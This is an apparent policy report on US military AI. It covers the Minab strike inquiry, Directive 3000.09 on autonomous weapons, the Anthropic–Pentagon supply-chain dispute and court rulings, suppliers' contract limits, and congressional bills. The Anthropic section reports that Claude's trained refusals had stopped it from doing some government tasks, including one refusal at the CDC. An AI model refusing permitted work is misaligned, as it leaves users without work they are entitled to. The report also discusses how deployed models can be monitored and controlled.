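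The finding is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard of proof than a criminal trial requires. The finding also describes a country's state of mind. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* reports that the mission inferred recklessness partly from statements and actions by President Trump and Hegseth that dismissed practices for protecting civilians. Such evidence supports a case against the United States more readily than one against an officer who approved a target list.

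Experts disagree about individual liability. Bo thinks the failure to verify was so obvious that it would be hard to deny that the targeting staff at least accepted the risk. Just Security argues that an error based on an old database entry falls "well short" of the intent that the Rome Statute requires, and considers dereliction of duty a more realistic charge. Bo's inference is strongest for anyone who knew how old the data was and approved the strike anyway. It is weaker for an officer who believed that Maven had checked the data, because that belief, even if careless, is evidence that the officer did not consciously take a risk. Such an officer may have been negligent rather than reckless, and negligence is harder to punish as a war crime.

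The ICC may never consider the question because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it, although Iran could accept its jurisdiction over these events. American practice also makes a war crimes trial unlikely. After US forces struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military found that some personnel had broken the law of war but declined to call the violations war crimes because they were unintentional. Kumar describes the resulting discipline as minimal.

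### The records an investigation would need

Much of the dispute about Minab depends on facts that computer records could settle. Bo says systems of this kind can flag the age of data and prompt users to check it, so failing to set up those functions would itself be a failure of precaution. Palantir says it was not responsible for finding deficiencies in intelligence. Investigators would need to know which functions Maven had on February 28 and whether anyone had switched them on.

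For a strike that relied on a decision-support system, they would need:

- the target file, with the date and source of each entry and the name of whoever last checked it
- a preserved copy of the software version, its settings and the data it received
- the recommendation as the officers saw it, including any confidence score or warning
- the time each person spent on the target, what they checked and what they approved.

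A preserved copy of the software matters because suppliers keep updating it. With the original version, investigators could rerun the same data, replace the old satellite image with a recent one, and see whether the recommendation changed. An autonomous munition destroys its memory when it explodes, so it would have to transmit its sensor data and target classification before impact, which enemy jamming may prevent.

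Existing rules require investigations more clearly than they require detailed records of the AI systems involved. Just Security notes that customary law obliges states to investigate alleged war crimes by their forces, and that an instruction from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff requires reporting and investigation. The Federal Records Act requires American agencies to document their important decisions and preserve the records, but doesn't mention confidence scores or model versions. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI call for "traceable" systems with auditable methods and data, but don't specify what to keep or for how long. The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems but exempts those used exclusively for military purposes. A record-keeping clause in the Senate's draft defense bill would address part of this gap.

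The Cove proposes that units keep a record of every strike based on an AI recommendation, including the model used, its confidence, the checks that people made and any doubts about the training data. Bo suggests blockchain audit trails, which make later changes to a record easy to detect. That would help against tampering, but it wouldn't recover important facts that the system never recorded.

Outsiders also need access to the results. The Minab inquiry is an administrative investigation under Army Regulation 15-6, which establishes facts and recommends action but cannot convict anyone or compensate the families. The House Armed Services Committee's defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been all but complete for months, but the Pentagon maintains that the investigation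 is ongoing. A deadline that starts at completion might therefore not force the report's release.

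## The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons

Directive 3000.09, the most detailed American rule on autonomous weapons, applies while the Pentagon is designing, testing and buying a weapon, long before a strike. It requires realistic testing of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons, mostly offensive ones, in two rounds. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. The latest public version dates from January 2023. President Trump ordered an update that was due in September 2026, but it was not public by early December.

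### What the directive covers

The current directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), binds every part of the Pentagon, including the military services and the combatant commands that run operations, but not the CIA or the border police. It covers weapons from design to use, whether or not the force they apply is lethal.

The directive excludes mines, cyber capabilities, software that is not a weapon, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, unexploded ordnance, and munitions that an operator steers by hand, such as wire-guided missiles. A reconnaissance drone can therefore be fully autonomous without review under the directive as long as it is unarmed.

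Early research is also outside the policy, according to a briefing by Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, reported by Breaking Defense. Senior officials must first give approval before "formal development," which starts at Milestone B (the decision to begin full engineering work) for major programs and after the preliminary design review for others. Engineers can build and test an early prototype before then. The later approval is required before "fielding," which includes any operational use, however the weapon was bought, so the Pentagon cannot avoid it by calling a weapon used in combat a prototype.

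### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive's central rule is that a weapon must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define which level is appropriate or specify whether people must exercise their judgment at launch or just before impact.

Other provisions are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Its controls must show clearly what the system is doing, which actions it will take by itself, and how to switch its functions on and off. The relevant personnel must be able to understand and audit its technology and data.

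The limit on time and area is probably more useful than the phrase about judgment because testers can check it. If a munition lost its navigation signal and could no longer determine whether it was inside its search area, it would have to abandon the attack or contact its operator. But the limit depends on what the commander intends, so a commander can allow a nine-hour search along a populated coast, subject to the law of war.

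### Two common mistakes

When the Pentagon released the current version, Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). If senior officials refuse to approve a weapon, the Pentagon may not develop or field it, but the refusal applies only to that proposal and does not ban a type of weapon.

The directive does not require a person to approve every attack, and it even sets out a procedure for approving autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials have encouraged the mistaken belief that it requires such approval. In June 2026, one of them said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities," according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

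The official may have meant to describe current practice. In another statement that month, the Pentagon said its "AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets." This could be true of newer AI even though older automatic guns such as Phalanx do both. But the Pentagon was responding to questions about a revised targeting doctrine, which military leaders had approved in April without announcing it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine states that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems." Directive 3000.09 would permit such systems if they passed its tests and reviews.

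### Testing

The directive's testing requirements apply to all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those that need no senior approval. Testers must try a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts and uses countermeasures. They must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior," meaning behavior that nobody designed, and check that engineers can quickly reprogram any AI. The requirements apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon, including through fast-track programs.

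The directive does not set a maximum error rate. It aims to reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives," and its glossary says this does not mean the lowest possible risk. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds, but the directive contains none. If tests suggested that 8% of a munition's targets would be civilian vehicles, reviewers would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

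### Which weapons need senior approval

Every autonomous weapon needs senior approval unless an earlier approval covers it or its intended use falls within an exemption. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no autonomous mode. The other exemptions cover:

- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships and vehicles, against sudden or mass attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels
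- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming.

All three apply only to weapons that target "materiel," meaning military equipment. The Pentagon's dictionary counts ships, tanks and aircraft as materiel, so a defensive gun may be exempt even if it fires at an aircraft with a pilot inside.

Unless a weapon is exempt, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve its formal development. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must then all approve the weapon before it is fielded. A working group of specialists, including lawyers and testers, supports these officials.

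Before development, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that a realistic test plan exists, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, tests must have shown how reliable the weapon is under realistic conditions, operators must have adequate training, and the full legal review must be complete. A system must also be in place to monitor changes in the weapon's use, data or surroundings that could make it fail.

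The directive includes a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs this review. The table applies it to two imaginary new weapons, a ship's gun similar to Phalanx and a radar-hunting munition similar to Harpy.

| Question | Ship's gun | Radar-hunting munition |
|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier senior approval cover it, or is it only semi-autonomous? | No | No, because "enemy radars" is a class of target that no operator has narrowed down |
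| Does it defend a crewed platform or a staffed base, under supervision, against materiel? | Yes | No, it goes looking for targets |
| Does it defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, under supervision, against materiel? | No need to ask | No |
| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel? | No need to ask | No, it carries explosives |
| Result | Ordinary purchasing rules | Senior approval before development and again before fielding |

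Small changes could reverse either result. The gun would need senior approval if the Navy also wanted it to select people as targets, or if nobody could stop it in time. The munition would be exempt if it could only attack a particular radar that an operator had picked. If it kept the area search as a second mode, it would still need approval, because the directive covers weapons "with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes."

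An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Commanders also need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption.

The procedure relies heavily on the military services to classify their own weapons correctly. A service submits a weapon for review if it concludes that review is necessary, and the working group advises on that question only when asked. Purchasing rules must require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, but the directive does not require them or anyone else to publish the explanation. Homing missiles are likely to be the difficult cases, because their classification can depend on the crew's tactics.

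Outsiders know little about how often the Pentagon has used the procedure. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version took effect, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). By August 2023, an official said the process had started but would not discuss the classified details. The 2019 statement could mean that the services were not trying to build such weapons, or that they designed them to fit the exemptions. Outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is without figures on approvals and refusals.

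### Waivers and the duty to tell Congress

In cases of urgent military need, any of the three under secretaries involved, or the vice chairman, may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgent military need or limit how long a waiver may last.

A waiver can remove the directive's requirements for senior review. The weapon still needs testing and a legal review by its service, because those duties are in another part of the directive. The waiver mainly removes an independent check by officials outside the service that wants the weapon.

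Since December 2025, section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act has required the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The requirement is now section 130g of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. The notice must explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified but may include a classified annex.

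The law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers but gives Congress no veto over them. The notice may arrive a month after the waiver, when troops could already be using the weapon. Congress does not have to publish the notice, and the requirement does not cover weapons that a service has classified as exempt. The law also covers waivers under "any successor directive," but if a new directive abolished the senior review, the Pentagon would have no waivers to report under this section.

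### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The original policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), already had the standard of appropriate human judgment and the two rounds of approval. The table lists the main differences.

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive weapons exempt from review | Those protecting crewed platforms and staffed bases, if they do not select humans as targets | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and networks of defensive weapons, all against materiel only |
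| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as expected | To provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Changes after initial operational testing | Testers must examine every new operating state | Testers examine new operating states as the Pentagon's testing office directs |
| Loss of the radio link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms may not start selecting targets | No separate rule |
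| AI | No specific requirements | Weapons must comply with the Pentagon's AI principles |
| Waivers | Cannot remove the legal review from the senior approval process | No such exception |

The 2023 version made the policy stricter in some ways, adding the geographic limit and the check on risks to non-targets. Other changes gave the Pentagon more freedom, particularly the exemption for guarding uncrewed vessels. Under the 2012 text, a supervised automatic gun on an uncrewed ship would have needed senior approval even if it only shot down incoming missiles.

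The directive no longer has a rule on lost radio links. However, a drone designed to choose its own targets when an enemy jams its link still cannot use the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, because it has an autonomous mode. The 2012 rule was clearer, though, and jamming is now one of the main reasons armies want autonomous drones.

Horowitz called the 2023 version "not a major policy change" and the edits relatively minor clarifications. He attributed the timing to a rule that the Pentagon must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Lawfare likewise concluded that the revision was meant to clarify the policy without changing much of its substance.

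Human Rights Watch considered the revised policy inadequate because it regulates autonomous weapons, many of which the group wants banned by treaty. The text is open to similar objections because it leaves its central standard undefined, binds only one department, and lets a single official waive its strictest procedure. In its defense, the Pentagon argues that no single level of control suits both a ship's gun and a loitering munition. Horowitz also told NOTUS that his team had written the policy so that it could adapt to new technologies.

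A flexible standard is reasonable for weapons that differ so much, but it works only if reviewers are willing to reject some of them. The Pentagon could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many weapons it has reviewed and how many it has rejected, without naming them.

### The update ordered in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, a general order on AI in national security that also covers suppliers' contracts. It gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that.

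By early December, three months after the deadline, no updated version was public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without publishing it. It cleared both earlier versions for public release, and the fiscal 2024 NDAA requires it to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. Until a new version appears, the January 2023 text is the best evidence of the rules. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex on sensitive issues, so some rules on military AI may stay secret.

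NSPM-11 gives little indication of what the new directive should contain. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy, which calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also for rigorous testing. The policy does not mention appropriate human judgment, so Hegseth could keep, rewrite or drop the standard.

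The memorandum could be stricter than the current directive in one respect. It requires all AI that national security agencies adopt to be "controllable," which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed." Read literally, this would rule out an AI munition that nobody can monitor or correct after launch. The Pentagon would more likely interpret it as requiring that engineers be able to correct the software between missions.

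A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rushed revision could lead to more friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an allied country might close its bases or airspace to US forces if an American weapon killed civilians there, and that an enemy could try to cause such an accident by deceiving a poorly tested system. He requested answers by June 26, including whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk. He had not received a reply when NOTUS interviewed him the week after he sent the letter.

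Horowitz was less worried because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Commanders do have strong reasons to avoid weapons that might hit their own troops. But they have less direct experience of the harm when a weapon mistakes a distant civilian truck for a military one, so their self-interest protects civilians less. Senators have proposed putting parts of the directive into law, which would limit what the Pentagon could remove by revising it.

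Some analysts want the update to cover more software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of programs that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system. This would close a gap, since the directive now excludes decision-support systems that are not weapons. But it would not by itself subject a program like Maven to senior review, because the enlarged system would be semi-autonomous, and therefore exempt, if a person still selected every target. It would mainly apply the directive's requirements for testing, training and clear displays to more software. That could still be valuable after the strike on the school in Minab.

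### Evidence on compliance

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published the best recent evidence on October 14, 2026. It surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report, gives these results:

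- Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations.
- Four said that the project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, and some were at an early stage. Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are across the Pentagon. The first result may be encouraging, since teams are supposed to look for risks. The third is the most troubling, because software that performs well in tests can perform worse when the enemy or the surroundings change.

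The survey measured compliance with six principles from a 2021 memo, not with Directive 3000.09. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the memo is not an instruction. But the directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's AI ethics principles and with its strategy for putting responsible AI into practice. A weapons project that fails to follow that strategy could therefore violate the directive. The published figures do not show how many of the ten projects were weapons.

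Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the strategy's 64 planned efforts were unfinished in April 2026. The office responsible for them had filled three of its ten authorized positions in February, and its coordinating council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to deal with the staffing problem and give the council a formal charter, but had done neither by October 22.

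Cuts to the testing office are a more direct threat to the directive. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for realistic tests and judges whether weapons have met them. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff. The office's authorized civilian positions fell from 89 that May to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of programs it oversaw dropped from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025.

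Remaining staff told GAO that they had to oversee more programs, sometimes in fields where they lacked expertise. They thought the cuts made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. They also worried that the services could use a fast-track purchasing route to avoid some tests. The office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs on that route in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

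The directive still requires the services to test those other weapons, but the testing office approves test plans only for major programs and others it has chosen to oversee. For a small drone outside both groups, the service that wants the weapon may also be the only organization that checks its tests. The 2023 revision made the directive more dependent on the office by leaving the office to decide when testers must examine a weapon's new operating states. Neither GAO report shows that the Pentagon has fielded an autonomous weapon in violation of the directive, but both report that the department has fewer people who could notice a violation.

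### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command will put more pressure on the review process. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a November 30 memo that sets the command's schedule. The Pentagon is to consult Congress about the command's powers by December 31 and send the President its choice of commander by January 7, 2027. The command should be able to begin operations by October 1, 2027.

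The command's mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed forces and to win "the cost exchange," which means making an enemy spend more on defense than the attack costs. Many of its drones may be remotely piloted or semi-autonomous and so need no senior approval. But if one operator is to control hundreds of drones under heavy jamming, the command will want weapons that select targets themselves. Each substantially new design would then have to pass the senior review twice.

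Hegseth said in a January speech that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment," KJZZ reported. He could shorten the reviews by revising the directive, and his deputy could waive them. According to the November memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass legislation for the command.

The current directive would bind the new command's commander, like every other combatant commander, in the use of autonomous weapons. Responsibility for the weapons the command builds or buys is less clear. The directive requires the heads of the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies to test weapons, train operators and submit designs for senior approval. If the new command gets its own purchasing powers, the Pentagon will need to add it to that list.

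## Limits that AI suppliers write into military contracts

A company that sells AI to the Pentagon can use its contract to forbid uses that American law allows, including fully autonomous weapons. Once its model runs on a classified network, however, the company can do little to check whether the military complies. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to stop accepting such limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, insisted on keeping two limits, and the Pentagon barred the company from its supply chain. One federal court has since ruled against the government and another for it, under different statutes.

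### What a supplier can enforce

A usage policy lists the uses that a customer promises to avoid. If the Pentagon broke such a promise, the supplier could claim damages, but courts rarely order the government to perform a contract. Under most federal contracts, the supplier must also keep working during a dispute. Many military users get a model through another company, such as a cloud provider. The model's maker would then normally have to bring its claim through that company.

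Before a supplier could respond to a breach of a contract limit, it would have to learn of the breach. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what Anthropic can do after it delivers Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security agencies.

| Restriction | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov after delivery |
|---|---|---|
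| Training that makes the model decline some requests | Yes | Yes, but Anthropic cannot alter the delivered copy |
| Live monitoring | Detects harmful use and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Customers agree to it | A contractual promise only, since Anthropic cannot see what users ask |

Anthropic also cannot shut down the model after delivering it. To change the model's behavior, the company must train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving.

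Training is therefore the only technical restriction that remains after delivery, and it is imprecise. A model may refuse a permitted task or help with a forbidden one because its input often does not show how its answers will be used. For example, software may be given a photograph of a vehicle to identify, with no indication that a munition will attack the vehicle.

### What "any lawful use" allows

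Hegseth's memorandum of January 9, 2026 requires an "any lawful use" provision in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The provision places no limits on the military beyond those already in law.

If the Pentagon wanted a model to control a drone swarm that finds and attacks tanks without anyone approving the targets, no statute would forbid it. The law of war and Directive 3000.09 would still apply, but the Pentagon can waive the directive's senior review or rewrite the directive. A supplier would struggle to argue that the use was unlawful because it broke a policy that had been officially waived.

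The meaning of "any lawful use" changes with the law. If Congress passed one of the bills that the dispute prompted, the provision would permit fewer uses without anyone amending a contract. Until then, the Pentagon's lawyers mostly decide what is lawful, often based on classified facts that the supplier never sees.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for some time. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

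In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses," according to Anthropic's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic gave up its other restrictions but kept those two. The California district court's order records what followed:

- **December 4 to January 15.** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, began exchanging emails and draft contract terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance.
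- **February 24.** Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable" but gave him three days to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.
- **February 26.** Amodei refused publicly. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that some uses were beyond what current technology could do safely and reliably.
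- **February 27.** President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company.
- **March 3 to 5.** Hegseth signed the formal determination. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. The day after that, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

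Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to national security. But the Pentagon had a practical reason to worry. Michael later testified that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 4 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. An officer under missile attack would hardly have time to make that call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

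### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. The government had rarely used either law in this way, and Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use, in September 2025.

The first, section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that Anthropic did not meet this definition. She also found that the government had retaliated against the company's speech and denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Lin noted that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

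The second statute, section 4713 of Title 41, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or control how it works. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on September 25, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation under this law. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would perform when needed. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why," as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

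The evidence that Claude Gov would refuse requests unpredictably was thin, although the concern is reasonable. One of the refusals occurred when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority relied instead on the company's control over training and its theoretical ability to supply updates.

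The ruling could apply to most other AI companies too, because they also train their models to refuse some requests. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that it might cover a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean subversive or deceptive conduct, like the words around it in the statute. Her reading fits a law about sabotage better, although the majority is right that Congress wrote "any person" in this statute and "an adversary" in the other.

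The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin emphasized a memo by Michael that listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the company posed a growing risk. The D.C. Circuit attributed the action to a contract dispute. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority pointed out that the Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a January essay calling for limits on AI weapons. The timing cannot settle the question, because Amodei's February 26 statement both refused the contract term and criticized the Pentagon publicly. Michael's memo is better evidence, and it cites both the company's terms and its publicity.

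Because Anthropic lost under one statute, the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Hegseth's original announcement went much further, but according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers said in the California case that his directives would not stop military contractors from using Claude for other customers. It remains unclear whether a contractor may use accounting software that runs on Claude if the software indirectly supports a Pentagon contract.

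Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The designation stays in force in the meantime because the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend it.

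### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, and published some of the terms. Google followed in April, and The Information reported parts of that contract.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms | Google's reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | All lawful uses except two | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
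| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not independently direct weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | The model is not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
| Technical safeguards | Training only, once Claude Gov is delivered | OpenAI runs its own safeguards and provides the model only through the cloud | Google helps adjust its safeguards at the government's request |

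OpenAI's clause on weapons forbids less than it may seem to, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so the Pentagon could not loosen the clause by weakening the directive later. Keeping the model in the cloud may be the more effective limit, because a munition that has lost its radio link could not use the model to choose a target. A connected drone might still use it that way.

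Google's terms reportedly give it no right to veto lawful government decisions, so its language on weapons is closer to a statement of intended use than to a prohibition it could enforce.

In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater." That criticism is fairer when applied to the contract language, which largely repeats limits the Pentagon already had, but it is too harsh on the cloud restriction, which affects what the military can physically do with the model.

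### The June memorandum

NSPM-11, Trump's June order on AI in national security, makes this an issue for more than one company. It has clauses on vendors that could disable or restrict a system and on ending contracts. These clauses are instructions to agencies, so they affect suppliers through the terms agencies offer and whether they keep buying.

The risk that a supplier will disable a system is different from the risk that it will restrict how the system is used. Anthropic could not have disabled Claude Gov on a classified network, but the company's usage policy and the model's training did restrict its use. A company that runs its model in its own cloud has more power to interrupt service, even if its contract promises all lawful uses. OpenAI's arrangement could therefore carry a greater risk of a shutdown than Anthropic's did. An agency can reduce that risk by keeping a tested copy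 of the model on its own network or having a second supplier ready.

The instructions on ending contracts add limited legal power because the government can already end most of its contracts for its own convenience. It doesn't have to show that the supplier did anything wrong, as long as it pays for work already done. A presidential order makes officials more likely to use that power and gives suppliers a reason to drop their restrictions before negotiations begin.

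### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument against these limits is that voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, but neither controls a company's usage policy. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* calls such policies "reverse regulation." It accepts that they are generally legal and common, but objects to private companies using their leverage to settle basic questions of national security and privacy. A military that bought models from five suppliers might also have to follow five sets of rules, and a new chief executive could change any of them.

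This argument supports rules made by Congress better than the "any lawful use" standard. A cabinet secretary chose that standard, and it leaves the executive branch to set its own limits where Congress has not legislated.

Anthropic justifies the weapons limit mainly by its knowledge of the product. Amodei wrote that the company based its limits on how the models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing military expertise. Manufacturers routinely set limits of this kind; a helicopter's maker, for example, specifies the most weight it can safely lift. *Anthropic’s line in the sand*, from the human rights institute IHRB, supports the refusal because weapons that choose targets without human intervention can endanger both civilians and combatants. The Pentagon can run its own tests, but the company that trained a model may know about weaknesses that those tests miss.

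That argument would no longer hold if testing showed that a model could do the job reliably. Amodei allowed for this in his February statement, where he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defense. The surveillance limit depends more on values. An AI company has no special expertise in values, but it may still decline to sell its product for a purpose it considers wrong.

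A limit also has to be clear enough for a commander to follow. One Lawfare writer supports Anthropic's lawsuit but thinks the company's limits need "some refinement." For instance, a ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" does not make clear whether Claude may plan the route of a munition that then selects its own target. Suppliers and the Pentagon could settle such cases before deployment, when a disagreement takes time and money to resolve but does not interrupt an operation.

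Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, and neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to switch. Both sides could therefore have kept their principles by ending the contract. The remaining dispute is whether the government may also keep a company out of other contractors' military work because of limits the company openly disclosed.

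## Bills in Congress on autonomous force

No federal statute prohibits the Pentagon from using autonomous conventional weapons. In 2026, members of Congress introduced at least six bills to restrict such weapons, and the Senate Armed Services Committee included much of two of them in its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA. Only one of the six, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's, would ban autonomous weapons as a class. None had become law by December 5, 2026.

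### What a statute would change

The Secretary of Defense can rewrite Directive 3000.09, and the deputy secretary can waive its senior reviews. Officials could not rewrite a statute, and could waive it only if its text allowed. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would let the Secretary waive its limits on conventional weapons for up to a year at a time. Gillibrand's has no comparable waiver. The Coons–Reed bill would let an under secretary temporarily waive the updated legal review that a weapon needs before fielding, if the weapon is for a real conflict or a compelling national interest. The text allows the waiver "for longer than one year," which looks like a drafting error for "no longer than."

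The bills would also expand the Pentagon's reporting to Congress. It must already notify Congress of waivers and, under section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 NDAA, report periodically through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The Coons–Reed bill would require annual reports until 2037. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, written with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, would give the defense committees a regular summary of the autonomous weapons in development or in use.

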